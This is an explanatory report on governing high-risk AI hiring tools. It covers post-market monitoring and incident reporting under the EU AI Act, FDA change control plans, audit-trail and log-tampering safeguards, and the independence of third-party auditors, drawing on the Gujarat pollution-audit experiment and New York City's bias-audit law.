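| New population | The employer opens a Warsaw office and receives Polish CVs | Accuracy for the new applicants |
| Drift in performance | Applicants start writing CVs with chatbots, so strong and weak ones look alike | The error rate, then the cause |
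| Incident | A rejected applicant shows that the tool misread her employment dates | Whether the same fault affected other people |
| New use | A manager uses the scores to choose staff for promotion | The whole list of hazards |

Drift is the hardest trigger to notice, because nobody has changed the software. The developer knows about a new model version, while the employer knows about the Warsaw office and the promotions, so neither can run the full cycle unless the other shares what it knows. A fixed review date, say once a year, is a sensible backstop for anything they both miss.

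### What Articles 9, 72 and 73 require

Article 9 of the AI Act describes risk management as a "continuous iterative process" that runs through the whole life of a high-risk system. The developer must identify and estimate the risks of the intended use and of foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. It must also evaluate any risks revealed by data collected after release.

Article 72 requires the developer to collect that data through a post-market monitoring system. The employer holds much of the data on the CV tool, but Article 26 requires the employer to inform the developer only where relevant. A developer that wants a monthly list of the recruiter's corrections should therefore include this in the contract.

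The Act does not set a method for analysing the data, as *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out. One developer might keep complaints in a spreadsheet while another tests a random sample every month, and both could say that they have a monitoring system. The Act does provide a baseline, because once the high-risk duties apply, the instructions for use must declare the level of accuracy that users can expect, according to *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026). If the developer declares an error rate of 2%, the employer can compare its own results with that figure. The same paper argues that when a developer keeps retraining a system, the declared level should describe the retraining process, because a test of one version does not describe the next.

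Article 73 requires the developer to report serious incidents. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. Serious incidents also include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, which is the part of the definition most likely to matter in recruitment. If the developer learns that its tool has unlawfully discriminated against women with career breaks, it must tell the authority, investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault.

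The definition mostly excludes near misses. A developer that finds the same bias in a test, before the tool has scored any real applicant, need not report it, even though other developers using the same language model could have learned from it. Sidhu and colleagues note that older high-risk industries systematically collect near misses, but that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. The deadlines start when the developer becomes aware of an incident, so a developer that never tests how its tool treats career breaks may never have anything to report. Incident reporting therefore depends on the quality of the monitoring under Article 72.

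Authorities can also learn only a limited amount from the reports. Mengesha and colleagues observe that nobody has a mandate to consolidate or publish them. Even published counts could mislead. Suppose authorities receive 40 reports about hiring tools one year and 80 the next, while the number of applicants screened triples. Reports per applicant have fallen by a third, and part of the rise in reports may have come from more people knowing how to complain. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate harm and exposure separately. They would classify this trend as "mitigating" if the reports reflected real harm, and as "escalating" if harm per applicant were rising while use held steady or grew. They recommend leaving the trend unclassified if the evidence is too weak to show either.

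### How many cases it takes to notice a problem

Suppose the CV tool normally makes the wrong shortlisting decision for 2% of applicants, and the employer wants to notice if that doubles to 4%. To find out, someone who has not seen the scores reads a random sample of CVs and counts the tool's mistakes. The employer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (a one-sided test, since it only looks for a rise). It also wants an 80% chance of noticing a real doubling, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of cases it needs is roughly

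n = [1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.04 × 0.96)]² ÷ (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 390

The 1.645 comes from the 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.842 comes from the 80% power. In 390 cases, the employer would expect about eight mistakes at the old rate and about 16 at the new one, and it should raise the alarm if it finds 13 or more.

An employer that checks 100 cases a week can detect a doubling in four weeks. One with only 10 applicants a week needs 39 weeks, or nine months, even if it checks every one of them. If a regulator required every employer to detect a doubling within a month, the small employer could not comply. If it instead required every employer to check 10 cases a week, a large employer that checked only that many would take nine months to detect a doubling, and the tool would have scored thousands of people by then.

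The small employer has to meet the duty in another way. It could have a recruiter make every decision, since reading all 10 CVs at five minutes each would take 50 minutes a week. It could also settle for detecting larger changes, because detecting a rise from 2% to 8% takes only about 70 cases, or seven weeks. The employer can also test 200 altered CVs in a day without waiting for anyone to apply.

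Pooling results across employers is better still. Suppose ten small employers use the same tool and its error rate doubles for all of them. If each monitors alone, the tool will have processed 3,900 applicants and made about 156 mistakes by the time every employer has enough cases to detect the change. If they send their results to the developer, it will have the 390 cases it needs after four weeks, when the tool has made about 16 mistakes. This is a strong argument for making the developer responsible for combining the data and requiring small deployers to supply it in a common format.

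An employer that runs the test on a new batch every four weeks has about an even chance of at least one false alarm a year, so its plan should specify what happens after an alarm. Checking a second sample before suspending the tool would usually be reasonable. An overall error rate can also hide harm to a small group, as it did in the developer's release test. If 5% of applicants have a career break and only their error rate rises, from 2% to 30%, the overall rate rises to just 3.4%, an increase the test may well miss.

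### Agreeing on changes in advance

Developers also change their systems deliberately, and fully reassessing every update would be slow. Medical device regulation has the clearest solution. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises devices before companies can sell them, and a significant change normally needs a new submission. A manufacturer can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its first application, describing future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

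The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025. A plan has three parts, which the FDA's December 2024 edition explains in detail:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, and whether it will reach every device or only some sites.
- The modification protocol covers how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
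- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

The manufacturer must keep test data separate from training data. It should compare each new version with the original device as well as with the last version, because a series of updates could each lose a little accuracy and still pass if compared only with the version before. If a change fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it records the failure and does not release the change. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan risks seizure of the device or an injunction.

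The FDA illustrates the limits of these plans with hypothetical examples. In one, software sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that the software still detects instability about as well as before. After retraining, the manufacturer finds that the software can now predict instability before it begins. This may be an improvement, but the plan did not include it, so the manufacturer needs a new submission before it can advertise the feature. In another example, a manufacturer may extend skin lesion software to more smartphones whose cameras meet a set specification, but may not switch to thermal cameras or offer the software directly to patients. A new use, or a patient population outside the original intended use, also requires a new submission, so plans mostly deal with new versions and drift.

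Regulators elsewhere are adopting the idea. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published the final version of *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, with much the same three parts. It recommends pass marks that are quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk and clinically meaningful. This is far more specific than "appropriate", but the numbers must still be set for each device. IMDRF also warns that the first review becomes more complex, so a plan saves work only if the manufacturer later uses it.

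Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. More than half of the 28 were in radiology. The share may have grown since the FDA finalised its guidance that December.

Published results from updates made under a plan are harder to find than plans. One example concerns Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease from CT scans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a study from the manufacturer, compared the authorised version with an update that also uses age, sex and lung function. In the same 300 patients, the old version detected 34 of the 83 who had the disease, while the new one detected 37 and gave slightly fewer false positives. The plan required the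 manufacturer to rule out a worsening of 10 percentage points in either measure. The update passed easily, though the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

This test shows that a plan can work as intended for one update. But it measured diagnosis on scans from 2005 to 2018, so it could not show whether patients did better or reveal drift in today's patients. Both versions detected only 11.8% of cases among people whose lungs still worked well, so an update can pass a test of being no worse than the original while keeping its biggest weakness.

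Plans also cover only the changes a manufacturer can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article on EU plans to adopt the same mechanism, says that developers of innovative AI often cannot predict changes when they apply. It adds that many manufacturers avoid the cost of reassessment by selling a model that never changes, which becomes less accurate as patients and clinical practice change. Requiring a full review of every update can therefore make a product less safe.

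Generative AI makes this approach even harder to apply. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use it, including how to monitor them after release. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the FDA's discussion paper suggests repeating benchmark tests on modified devices but does not specify what evidence a manufacturer needs when another AI model has selected the change. The agency's broader guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime has been a draft since January 2025. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is a priority for fiscal 2027.

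The AI Act similarly requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, unless the developer defined the change in advance and documented it in the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed that definition must be. The developer of the CV tool could write "periodic retraining to improve performance" and claim that this covers almost any change. An FDA-style definition would allow retraining on new applications for the same kinds of job only if the new version passed the career-break test and made no more errors than the original.

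The bigger difference is that the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before authorising it, whereas the developer of a hiring tool carries out its own conformity assessment and so would be approving its own plan. An employer can partly make up for this by attaching the list of permitted changes and their tests to the contract.

### A study of 480 incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure whether companies monitor their AI. It used automated text analysis to code 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, against nine provisions of the AI Act, the NIST framework and the GDPR. The companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of the incidents. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or lawsuits revealed the other 456. Of the 24, 87.5% were coded as fully or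 partly meeting the monitoring duty in Article 72 of the AI Act, compared with 5.3% of the rest.

This result is weaker evidence for internal monitoring than it looks, because it is partly built into the study's method. The study decided whether a company had met Article 72 by looking at how the incident came to light, together with keywords about monitoring. An incident detected by a company's own monitoring therefore automatically counted as some evidence that the company was monitoring, and the two groups would have differed sharply even if monitoring had no other effect. The study's significance test rules out chance but does not address this overlap. On the NIST framework, where the coding also covered matters such as withdrawing a faulty system, the gap was much smaller, at 95.8% against 58.1%.

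The study also uses "compliance" loosely. It applied Article 72 to all 480 incidents, which go back to 2020, four years before the EU adopted the Act. The coding shows whether public reports mentioned monitoring, not whether anyone broke the law. A newspaper story about a biased hiring tool may leave out the developer's monthly tests.

The sample is also skewed. The public seldom hears about faults that companies find and fix quickly, so the database misses many of monitoring's successes. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that companies with good monitoring may be better run in other ways. Records from inside companies look very different. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents, which implies that automated monitors caught most of the others. Those were faults in running a service, which software detects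 more easily than discrimination, but the contrast suggests that the 5% figure reflects what reaches the public more than how often monitoring works.

Mumtaz and colleagues nevertheless use the 24 incidents to project that compliance with the Act could rise from below 10% to above 85% if companies monitored their systems. They warn against reading this as a causal estimate, and even as a rough guide it relies on the circular coding. A fairer test would follow similar companies, some with monitoring and some without, and have outsiders check the same random sample of decisions at each.

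## What must an audit trail record?

An outsider checking past decisions can only work from what someone recorded at the time. Suppose the woman in 140th place complains that the CV tool marked her down for her career break. An investigator has to find out whether she would have reached the top 20 if the tool had ignored the break.

### Reconstructing one rejection

| Record | Example | Why the investigator needs it |
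|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2028, 14:02:11 UTC | To put events in order |
| Input | The job description and the text the tool extracted from her CV | The tool may have misread the original file |
| Version | Tool 4.2, with its language model, prompt and settings | An update may have changed how the tool treats breaks |
| Output | Score 61, rank 140 of 400 | To compare her with other applicants |
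| Threshold | Top 20, which for this vacancy meant a score of 78 | To see how far she was from the shortlist |
| Reviewer | Recruiter 7, who never opened the CV | To see whether a person was involved |
| Change | None | To separate the tool's decision from the recruiter's |

With these records, the investigator can rerun version 4.2 on the same CV, then run it on a copy with the two-year gap filled. If the original scores 61 and the copy scores 80, she missed out on a place because of the gap. The tool's own list of reasons would be weaker evidence, because a language model can give a plausible reason that had little effect on the score.

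The investigator can't do this if the developer kept the version number but deleted the version itself. A developer that rents its language model may lose access to the old version within months, so it should run such tests while it can and keep the results. Language models can also give different answers to the same input, so each test needs repeating. If the original scores between 58 and 64 over 50 runs and the copy between 79 and 83, the break clearly mattered. If both range from 55 to 85, the investigator can conclude little about her case.

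To find out why the tool penalises breaks, the investigator has to examine the training data. aai-institute's *Record-keeping* page, a guide for engineers, recommends giving every dataset and every training run a unique identifier, so that someone can later trace a model to the data used to train it.

The record of human review needs to include more than the reviewer's name. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight, and that an employer needs to show who reviewed the output, what authority they had, what should have made them step in and whom they could turn to. For the CV tool, the most useful addition is probably the times at which the recruiter opened and closed each CV, because they would distinguish a real review from a quick click on "agree".

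### What an AI agent adds

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, choosing each step itself and using tools such as web search or email. Suppose the employer replaces the CV tool with an agent that takes 40 steps per applicant. At step 7 it searches for the woman's former employer and finds an article about someone else with her name, who left after a dispute. At step 12 it saves a note that she "left after a dispute", and at step 31 it uses the note to score her. A log that holds only her CV, the agent's version and the final score would not show the mistake.

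The log therefore has to record each step, along with a number identifying the step that led to it. Each time the agent uses a tool, the log should hold the exact request and response, since the web page may have changed by the time anyone investigates. It should also include the agent's instructions and permissions, whatever it read from or wrote to its memory, any approval it sought from a person, and failed attempts as well as successful ones. If the agent passes the applicant to a second agent that schedules interviews, both logs need the same case number.

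This raises the number of entries per vacancy from 400 to at least 16,000, and few investigators will read them all. But an investigator can start from the score and follow the links back to the note and then the search.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's requirements are much less specific. The European Commission's *Article 12* text requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the developer's post-market monitoring, and to the deployer's monitoring. The article does not list what to record about a job applicant.

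It does have a list for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. The log must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. This would be a poor model for recruitment, because a CV tool that kept only the inputs that led to a "match" would keep the 20 CVs on the shortlist and lose the other 380, including the one under investigation.

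Article 19 requires developers to keep the logs, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19* page, and Article 26(6) requires deployers to do so. Both articles cover only logs under the company's control. The retention period must be "appropriate to the intended purpose" and at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions with their own governance rules must keep the logs as part of their financial-services records.

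Six months is short compared with the time people have to bring a claim. In Ireland, a rejected applicant normally has six months to complain of discrimination, and can get up to 12 if she shows reasonable cause for the delay. If the Dublin office rejects her on 3 March and deletes the log six months later, she could complain on the last permitted day and the employer would hear about it only after the log was gone. British equality law has long set a limit of three months, which Parliament has legislated to extend to six, and tribunals can accept late claims. Under UK data protection law, people can claim compensation up to six years later. In Colorado, an applicant has 300 days to file a discrimination charge, well within the three years for which the state's new law will require records.

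The employer in Dublin would do better to keep its logs for about 15 months, which covers the extended deadline and leaves some time for the complaint to arrive. Once a person complains, it should also stop deleting her records. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* treats the six months as a baseline for retention schedules, and an employer that treats it as the recommended period is taking a risk. Without the log, the employer may be unable to show that it had a lawful reason for the rejection.

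### What the draft standards add

CEN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1) is meant to support Article 12. Under the draft, the developer must identify situations that could cause harm, decide how much traceability each one needs, choose which events to log, and keep reassessing that choice. Harm includes interference with a person's fundamental rights, even if the person is unaware of it.

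Two details of the draft would help the rejected applicant. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the developer must design log retention to last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. Losing a job to another candidate is arguably irreversible, so six months might not be enough. The draft also counts an expected change that does not happen as an event, so a system can log that the recruiter didn't do a review they should have done.

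But the draft defines traceability in terms of the system, and individual decisions may get less attention. For Article 12, traceability means being able to reconstruct enough to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could show that version 4.2 ranked CVs for an office job, as intended, without showing why a particular applicant came 140th.

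The draft builds on ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging that is also unfinished. In the 2025 version, which CEN circulated for comment, a log entry typically has a time, a source, an event type, the data itself and a severity level. One event type is a user overriding the system. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summary lists three occasions for logging: normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. The log must also describe errors and how the system handled them, including retries and fallbacks, which would be useful for agents. The developer must explain and justify its criteria for choosing which events to log, so an authority could at least ask why a hiring tool does not log career breaks.

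*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical content, while the European one connects it to the AI Act and, once cited, provides the presumption of conformity. A developer that follows only ISO/IEC 24970 would not get the presumption. Smith reported in June 2026 that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one public enquiry.

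CEN lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date for prEN 18229-1, the draft that covers logging. If the Commission then cites it as quickly as it cited the quality management standard, the presumption of conformity will begin around early September 2027, three months before the duties apply. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that delayed AI drafts could skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well, and that comments from the enquiry would be left for the next version. If they do this with prEN 18229-1, anyone who asked in the summer of 2026 for more detail on individual decisions will have to wait for a second edition.

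### How to detect tampering

An employer facing a discrimination claim may be tempted to edit the log. The usual protection is a hash chain, which relies on a hash function. The function turns data of any length into a short code, and changing a single character of the data produces a completely different code. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice find different data that gives the same code.

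Each entry in the chain includes the hash of the entry before it. In symbols, the hash of entry *n* is

hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

where H is the hash function and eₙ is the content of the entry. The codes in this example are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool 4.2 starts ranking | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Applicant scores 61, rank 140 | 7c1e | a93f |
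| 3 | Recruiter closes the list without opening her CV | a93f | 5d02 |

Suppose someone changes the score in entry 2 from 61 to 41, to make the rejection look less close:

1. An auditor recalculates the hash of entry 2 and gets, say, e6b8.
2. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, a93f, so the chain is broken at that point.
3. To hide the change, the forger has to put e6b8 into entry 3, which changes the hash of entry 3, and so on to the end of the log.

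A computer can do this in seconds, so a chain that only the employer holds proves little. The employer also has to send the latest hash to someone else regularly, such as to an outside timestamping service every evening. If it sends 5d02 one evening, a forger who rewrites the log the next day will produce a hash that doesn't match the service's copy. The copy also exposes anyone who deletes the last few entries, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. A forger can still alter a day's entries until the hash is sent that evening, so an employer worried about this should send it more often.

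A hash chain cannot show that a log is true or complete. If the tool misread an applicant's employment dates and logged the misreading, the chain protects the wrong dates from later changes. If a manager used a recruiter's password, the manager's actions are logged under the wrong name. And if someone switched off logging for an afternoon, any rejections made that afternoon are missing from the chain. An auditor can catch some of these problems by comparing the log with a separate source. If the employer's mail server received 400 applications and the log has 397 scores, three scores are missing. Logs must also be kept outside the control of the system they record.

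The international draft requires organisations to identify what integrity protection their logs need, but does not prescribe a method. It mentions checks for tampering as something logging can include.

### Privacy, storage and secrecy

A complete log is also a large store of personal data, mostly about people the employer turned down. Data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it once they no longer need it. A log with 400 full CVs per vacancy is also an obvious target for hackers. The log records how long each recruiter spends on each CV too, which a manager could use to press recruiters to work faster.

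The employer can reduce the risk by keeping the CVs in a separate, encrypted store and putting only a case number and a hash of each CV in the main log. Staff who monitor error rates then never see a name, while an investigator with permission can look up one applicant. Deleting a CV from inside a hash chain would break the chain, but if the chain holds only the hash, the employer can delete the CV when the retention period ends. Someone could work out whether the hash of a short answer stands for "career break: yes" or "career break: no" by trying both, so the system should add a random number to such answers before hashing and delete that number along with the answer.

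Some tests need sensitive data that the employer would otherwise avoid. For example, it must know which applicants are disabled to check whether the tool marks them down. The recitals of the 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act extend to deployers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using such data to detect bias, in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary. This makes the test possible but does not justify adding everyone's medical details to a permanent log.

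Storage is a weaker objection for hiring tools. At 50 kilobytes per applicant, a vacancy with 400 applications takes 20 megabytes, so even 1,000 vacancies a year fit on a cheap memory stick. An agent that logs 40 steps of 20 kilobytes per applicant would need 320 gigabytes for the same vacancies, which is still affordable. Storage costs are a more serious problem for systems that process video. The international draft also warns that logging can slow an AI system down, and it allows the logging rate to vary, for instance by increasing during a cyberattack. Keeping old versions of a model working will often be more expensive than keeping the logs.

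The applicant can learn that her career break lowered her score by 19 points without seeing the prompt that tells a language model how to score a CV. Developers may also object that logs reveal trade secrets such as this prompt, but they can keep the full configuration, put its hash in the log, and show the original to an authority or court that agrees to keep it confidential. The authority or court can then use the hash to check that the developer has not swapped the prompt for a more innocent-looking one. According to VDE, the international draft would let third parties see logs only if they have permission and can store and delete them securely. That seems reasonable as long as the developer does not decide alone who gets permission.

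### Whether records change anything

Aviation offers the best-known case for keeping records. When Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, investigators had a few automatic messages from the aircraft, which suggested faulty airspeed readings but could not explain the crash. Search teams recovered the flight recorders in May 2011, and before the end of that month investigators published an account of the flight's last minutes, including how the crew had responded. They had not been able to produce that account during the two years of searching for the recorders. One crash does not show how much time recorders save on average.

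Records can also change how people behave. Wouters and Bos, two Dutch road safety researchers, reported in 2000 on a trial of data recorders in company vehicles in Belgium and the Netherlands. They estimated that the recorders reduced accidents by about 20%. The drivers knew about the recorders and got feedback from them, so the trial does not separate the effect of being recorded from the effect of the feedback.

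A hospital trial that Jiang and colleagues published in 2022 helps separate the effect of keeping a log from the effect of acting on it. Software checked the access log for patient records and flagged employees who had opened files without authorisation. About half of them received a warning by email. Of those warned, 2% did it again, compared with 40% of those who got no warning. The hospital logged both groups in the same way, so the difference came from the warnings.

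A log that nobody reads can still be useful if being recorded makes people behave better, as it may with a driver or a nurse. But a CV tool will score career breaks the same way whether or not anyone logs the result, so any improvement has to come from the recruiter, who may read more carefully, or from the developer, who may find the fault and fix it. An employer that opens its logs only after a complaint does nothing for applicants with career breaks who never complain.

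## Can outside auditors be relied on?

Someone has to examine the CV tool without waiting for a complaint. So far that has mostly been its developer, which chose the groups to test and set its own limit. An outside auditor can repeat the test, question the choice of groups, and report to people who have no reason to take the developer's word. But *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) points out that while internal auditors may have a conflict of interest, external ones may not get the data they need.

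An outside auditor also has a conflict of interest if the company it audits picks and pays it. This is the usual arrangement, including for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Suppose an auditor earns £5,000 a year in profit from a developer and expects to keep the work for six years. Failing the developer's tool puts £30,000 at risk. If a false pass has a 2% chance of being discovered and would then cost the auditor £100,000, the expected cost of lying is £2,000. Most auditors probably don't calculate like this, but the developer doesn't need a dishonest auditor, because it can hire one with a reputation for being lenient.

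### An experiment with factory audits

The best evidence on this conflict comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by a firm that the plant chose and paid. Auditors were supposed to visit three times a year and take samples of air and waste water. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify dishonest auditors. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

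The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and moved about half of them, chosen at random, to a new system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

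The other plants kept the old system, but late in the second year the colleges measured a sample of them as well. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants over the legal limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found 59% over it. The auditors had placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, where the colleges found 19%. The auditors seem to have invented figures that were low enough to be legal but not so low that they looked suspicious. Across all pollutants, the auditors wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

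Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some were still dishonest, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings fell in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one. Better auditors joining the new system therefore cannot explain the result.

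About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The difference shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings to limit the effect of a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, although they give good reasons for thinking that the extreme readings were real.

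The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the cuts in pollution came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported their pollution accurately. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so under 10% of the time.

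Duflo and colleagues tested the new system as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. The parts probably also depend on each other. In the £30,000 example, back-checks that raised the chance of detection from 2% to 20% would raise the expected cost of lying to £20,000, which is still less than the auditor gains by lying. Random assignment removes the £30,000 gain, because the developer can no longer reward leniency with repeat business, but it would not stop the auditor from keeping the fee and skipping the tests.

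The researchers tentatively estimate the extra cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They warn that the effects might fade after two years, for instance if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

### What carries over to AI

The same conflict of interest arises when AI developers hire their own auditors, and the same remedy applies. A regulator could charge developers a levy, use it to pay auditors a fixed fee, and assign auditors to developers. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market in which someone other than the audited company hired the auditor.

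Back-checks are harder to copy in AI audits. In Gujarat the auditor and the college both measured milligrams of particulates per cubic metre at the same chimney, using the same procedure, and the law set the limit at 150. If their readings differed by a large and systematic amount, the auditor was probably lying. But two honest auditors of the CV tool could disagree completely because they chose different comparisons. One might compare men with women and report a small gap, while the other compares women with and without a career break and reports a very large one. A regulator that cut the first auditor's pay for inaccuracy would be punishing it for its choice of method.

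The regulator therefore has to prescribe a test before it can check auditors' work. The test with altered CVs would work, because a second auditor can back-check the first by submitting the same CVs to the same version of the tool and counting the results. This is easier than rechecking a plant's emissions, which change from day to day. A stored version of a tool can score the same CVs again a month later, with some random variation if it uses a language model. A prescribed test catches only the faults its designers thought of, so auditors also need time to look for others, and back-checks reveal little about how well they do that.

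Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could switch on their filters for the day. A developer could give the auditor a more careful version of its tool, so the auditor should test the version that scores real applicants, preferably without warning. Randomly assigned auditors may also need to stay longer with each developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, and a large AI developer's systems probably take longer to learn than a textile plant.

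The hardest condition to meet may be the regulator's willingness to act. Plants cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity in response to an accurate report. New York City has required audits of hiring tools without attaching any such consequence to the results.

### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the main calculation, the impact ratio, as

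impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.28, so the impact ratio for women is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70. The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women.

The law sets no pass mark. Federal guidelines on employee selection treat a ratio below 0.80 as a rough sign of adverse impact, and the city borrowed their method of calculation but not their threshold. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, confirms that the law "does not require any specific actions" after a poor result. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, although anyone who sues it under discrimination law could use the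 figure as evidence. The city's example of a bias audit includes a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, based on 12 people. Three of them scored above the median, and one more would have raised the ratio to 0.44.

An auditor can also follow the rules and miss the stage at which applicants are screened out. For a tool that scores people, the rules require the auditor to compare how many in each group score above the median. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply through the CV tool and 100 of each score in the top half, giving a perfect impact ratio of 1.00. But if the recruiter reads only the top 20 CVs, and those come from 17 men and three women, a woman's chance of having her CV read is less than a fifth of a man's.

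Pooling can also hide bias. A developer may combine data from several employers, and the city does not require the jobs to be similar. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for warehouse jobs, and the tool selects 60 men and 30 women. Another 100 men and 100 women apply for office jobs, and it selects 30 men and 60 women. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.50, but the tool has selected 90 men and 90 women overall, so the pooled ratio is 1.00. Pooling may be one explanation for a Stanford study's finding, reported in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), that hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role.

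Career breaks are not a required category, so the fault that denied the woman in 140th place a chance could appear only indirectly, in the figures for women. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision, including the recruiter's part.

The city rules out the most obvious conflicts of interest by excluding auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, work for the employer or the developer, or have a financial interest in either. But the employer or the developer can still choose the auditor, and the city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. The city's system is close to the one that failed in Gujarat and has fewer formal safeguards.

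### How few audits appeared, and how the city checked them

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every bias audit published under the law. By early November 2024, they had 44 reports covering 116 audits, in a city with a very large number of employers.

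These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because it applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. An employer using the CV tool might claim that its recruiter's judgement counts for more, but that is plausible only for the 20 CVs the recruiter read, not the other 380. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that published no audit has no such tool, has decided that it is exempt, or is ignoring the law. Employers with embarrassing results also have the strongest reason to decide that they are exempt, so the published audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

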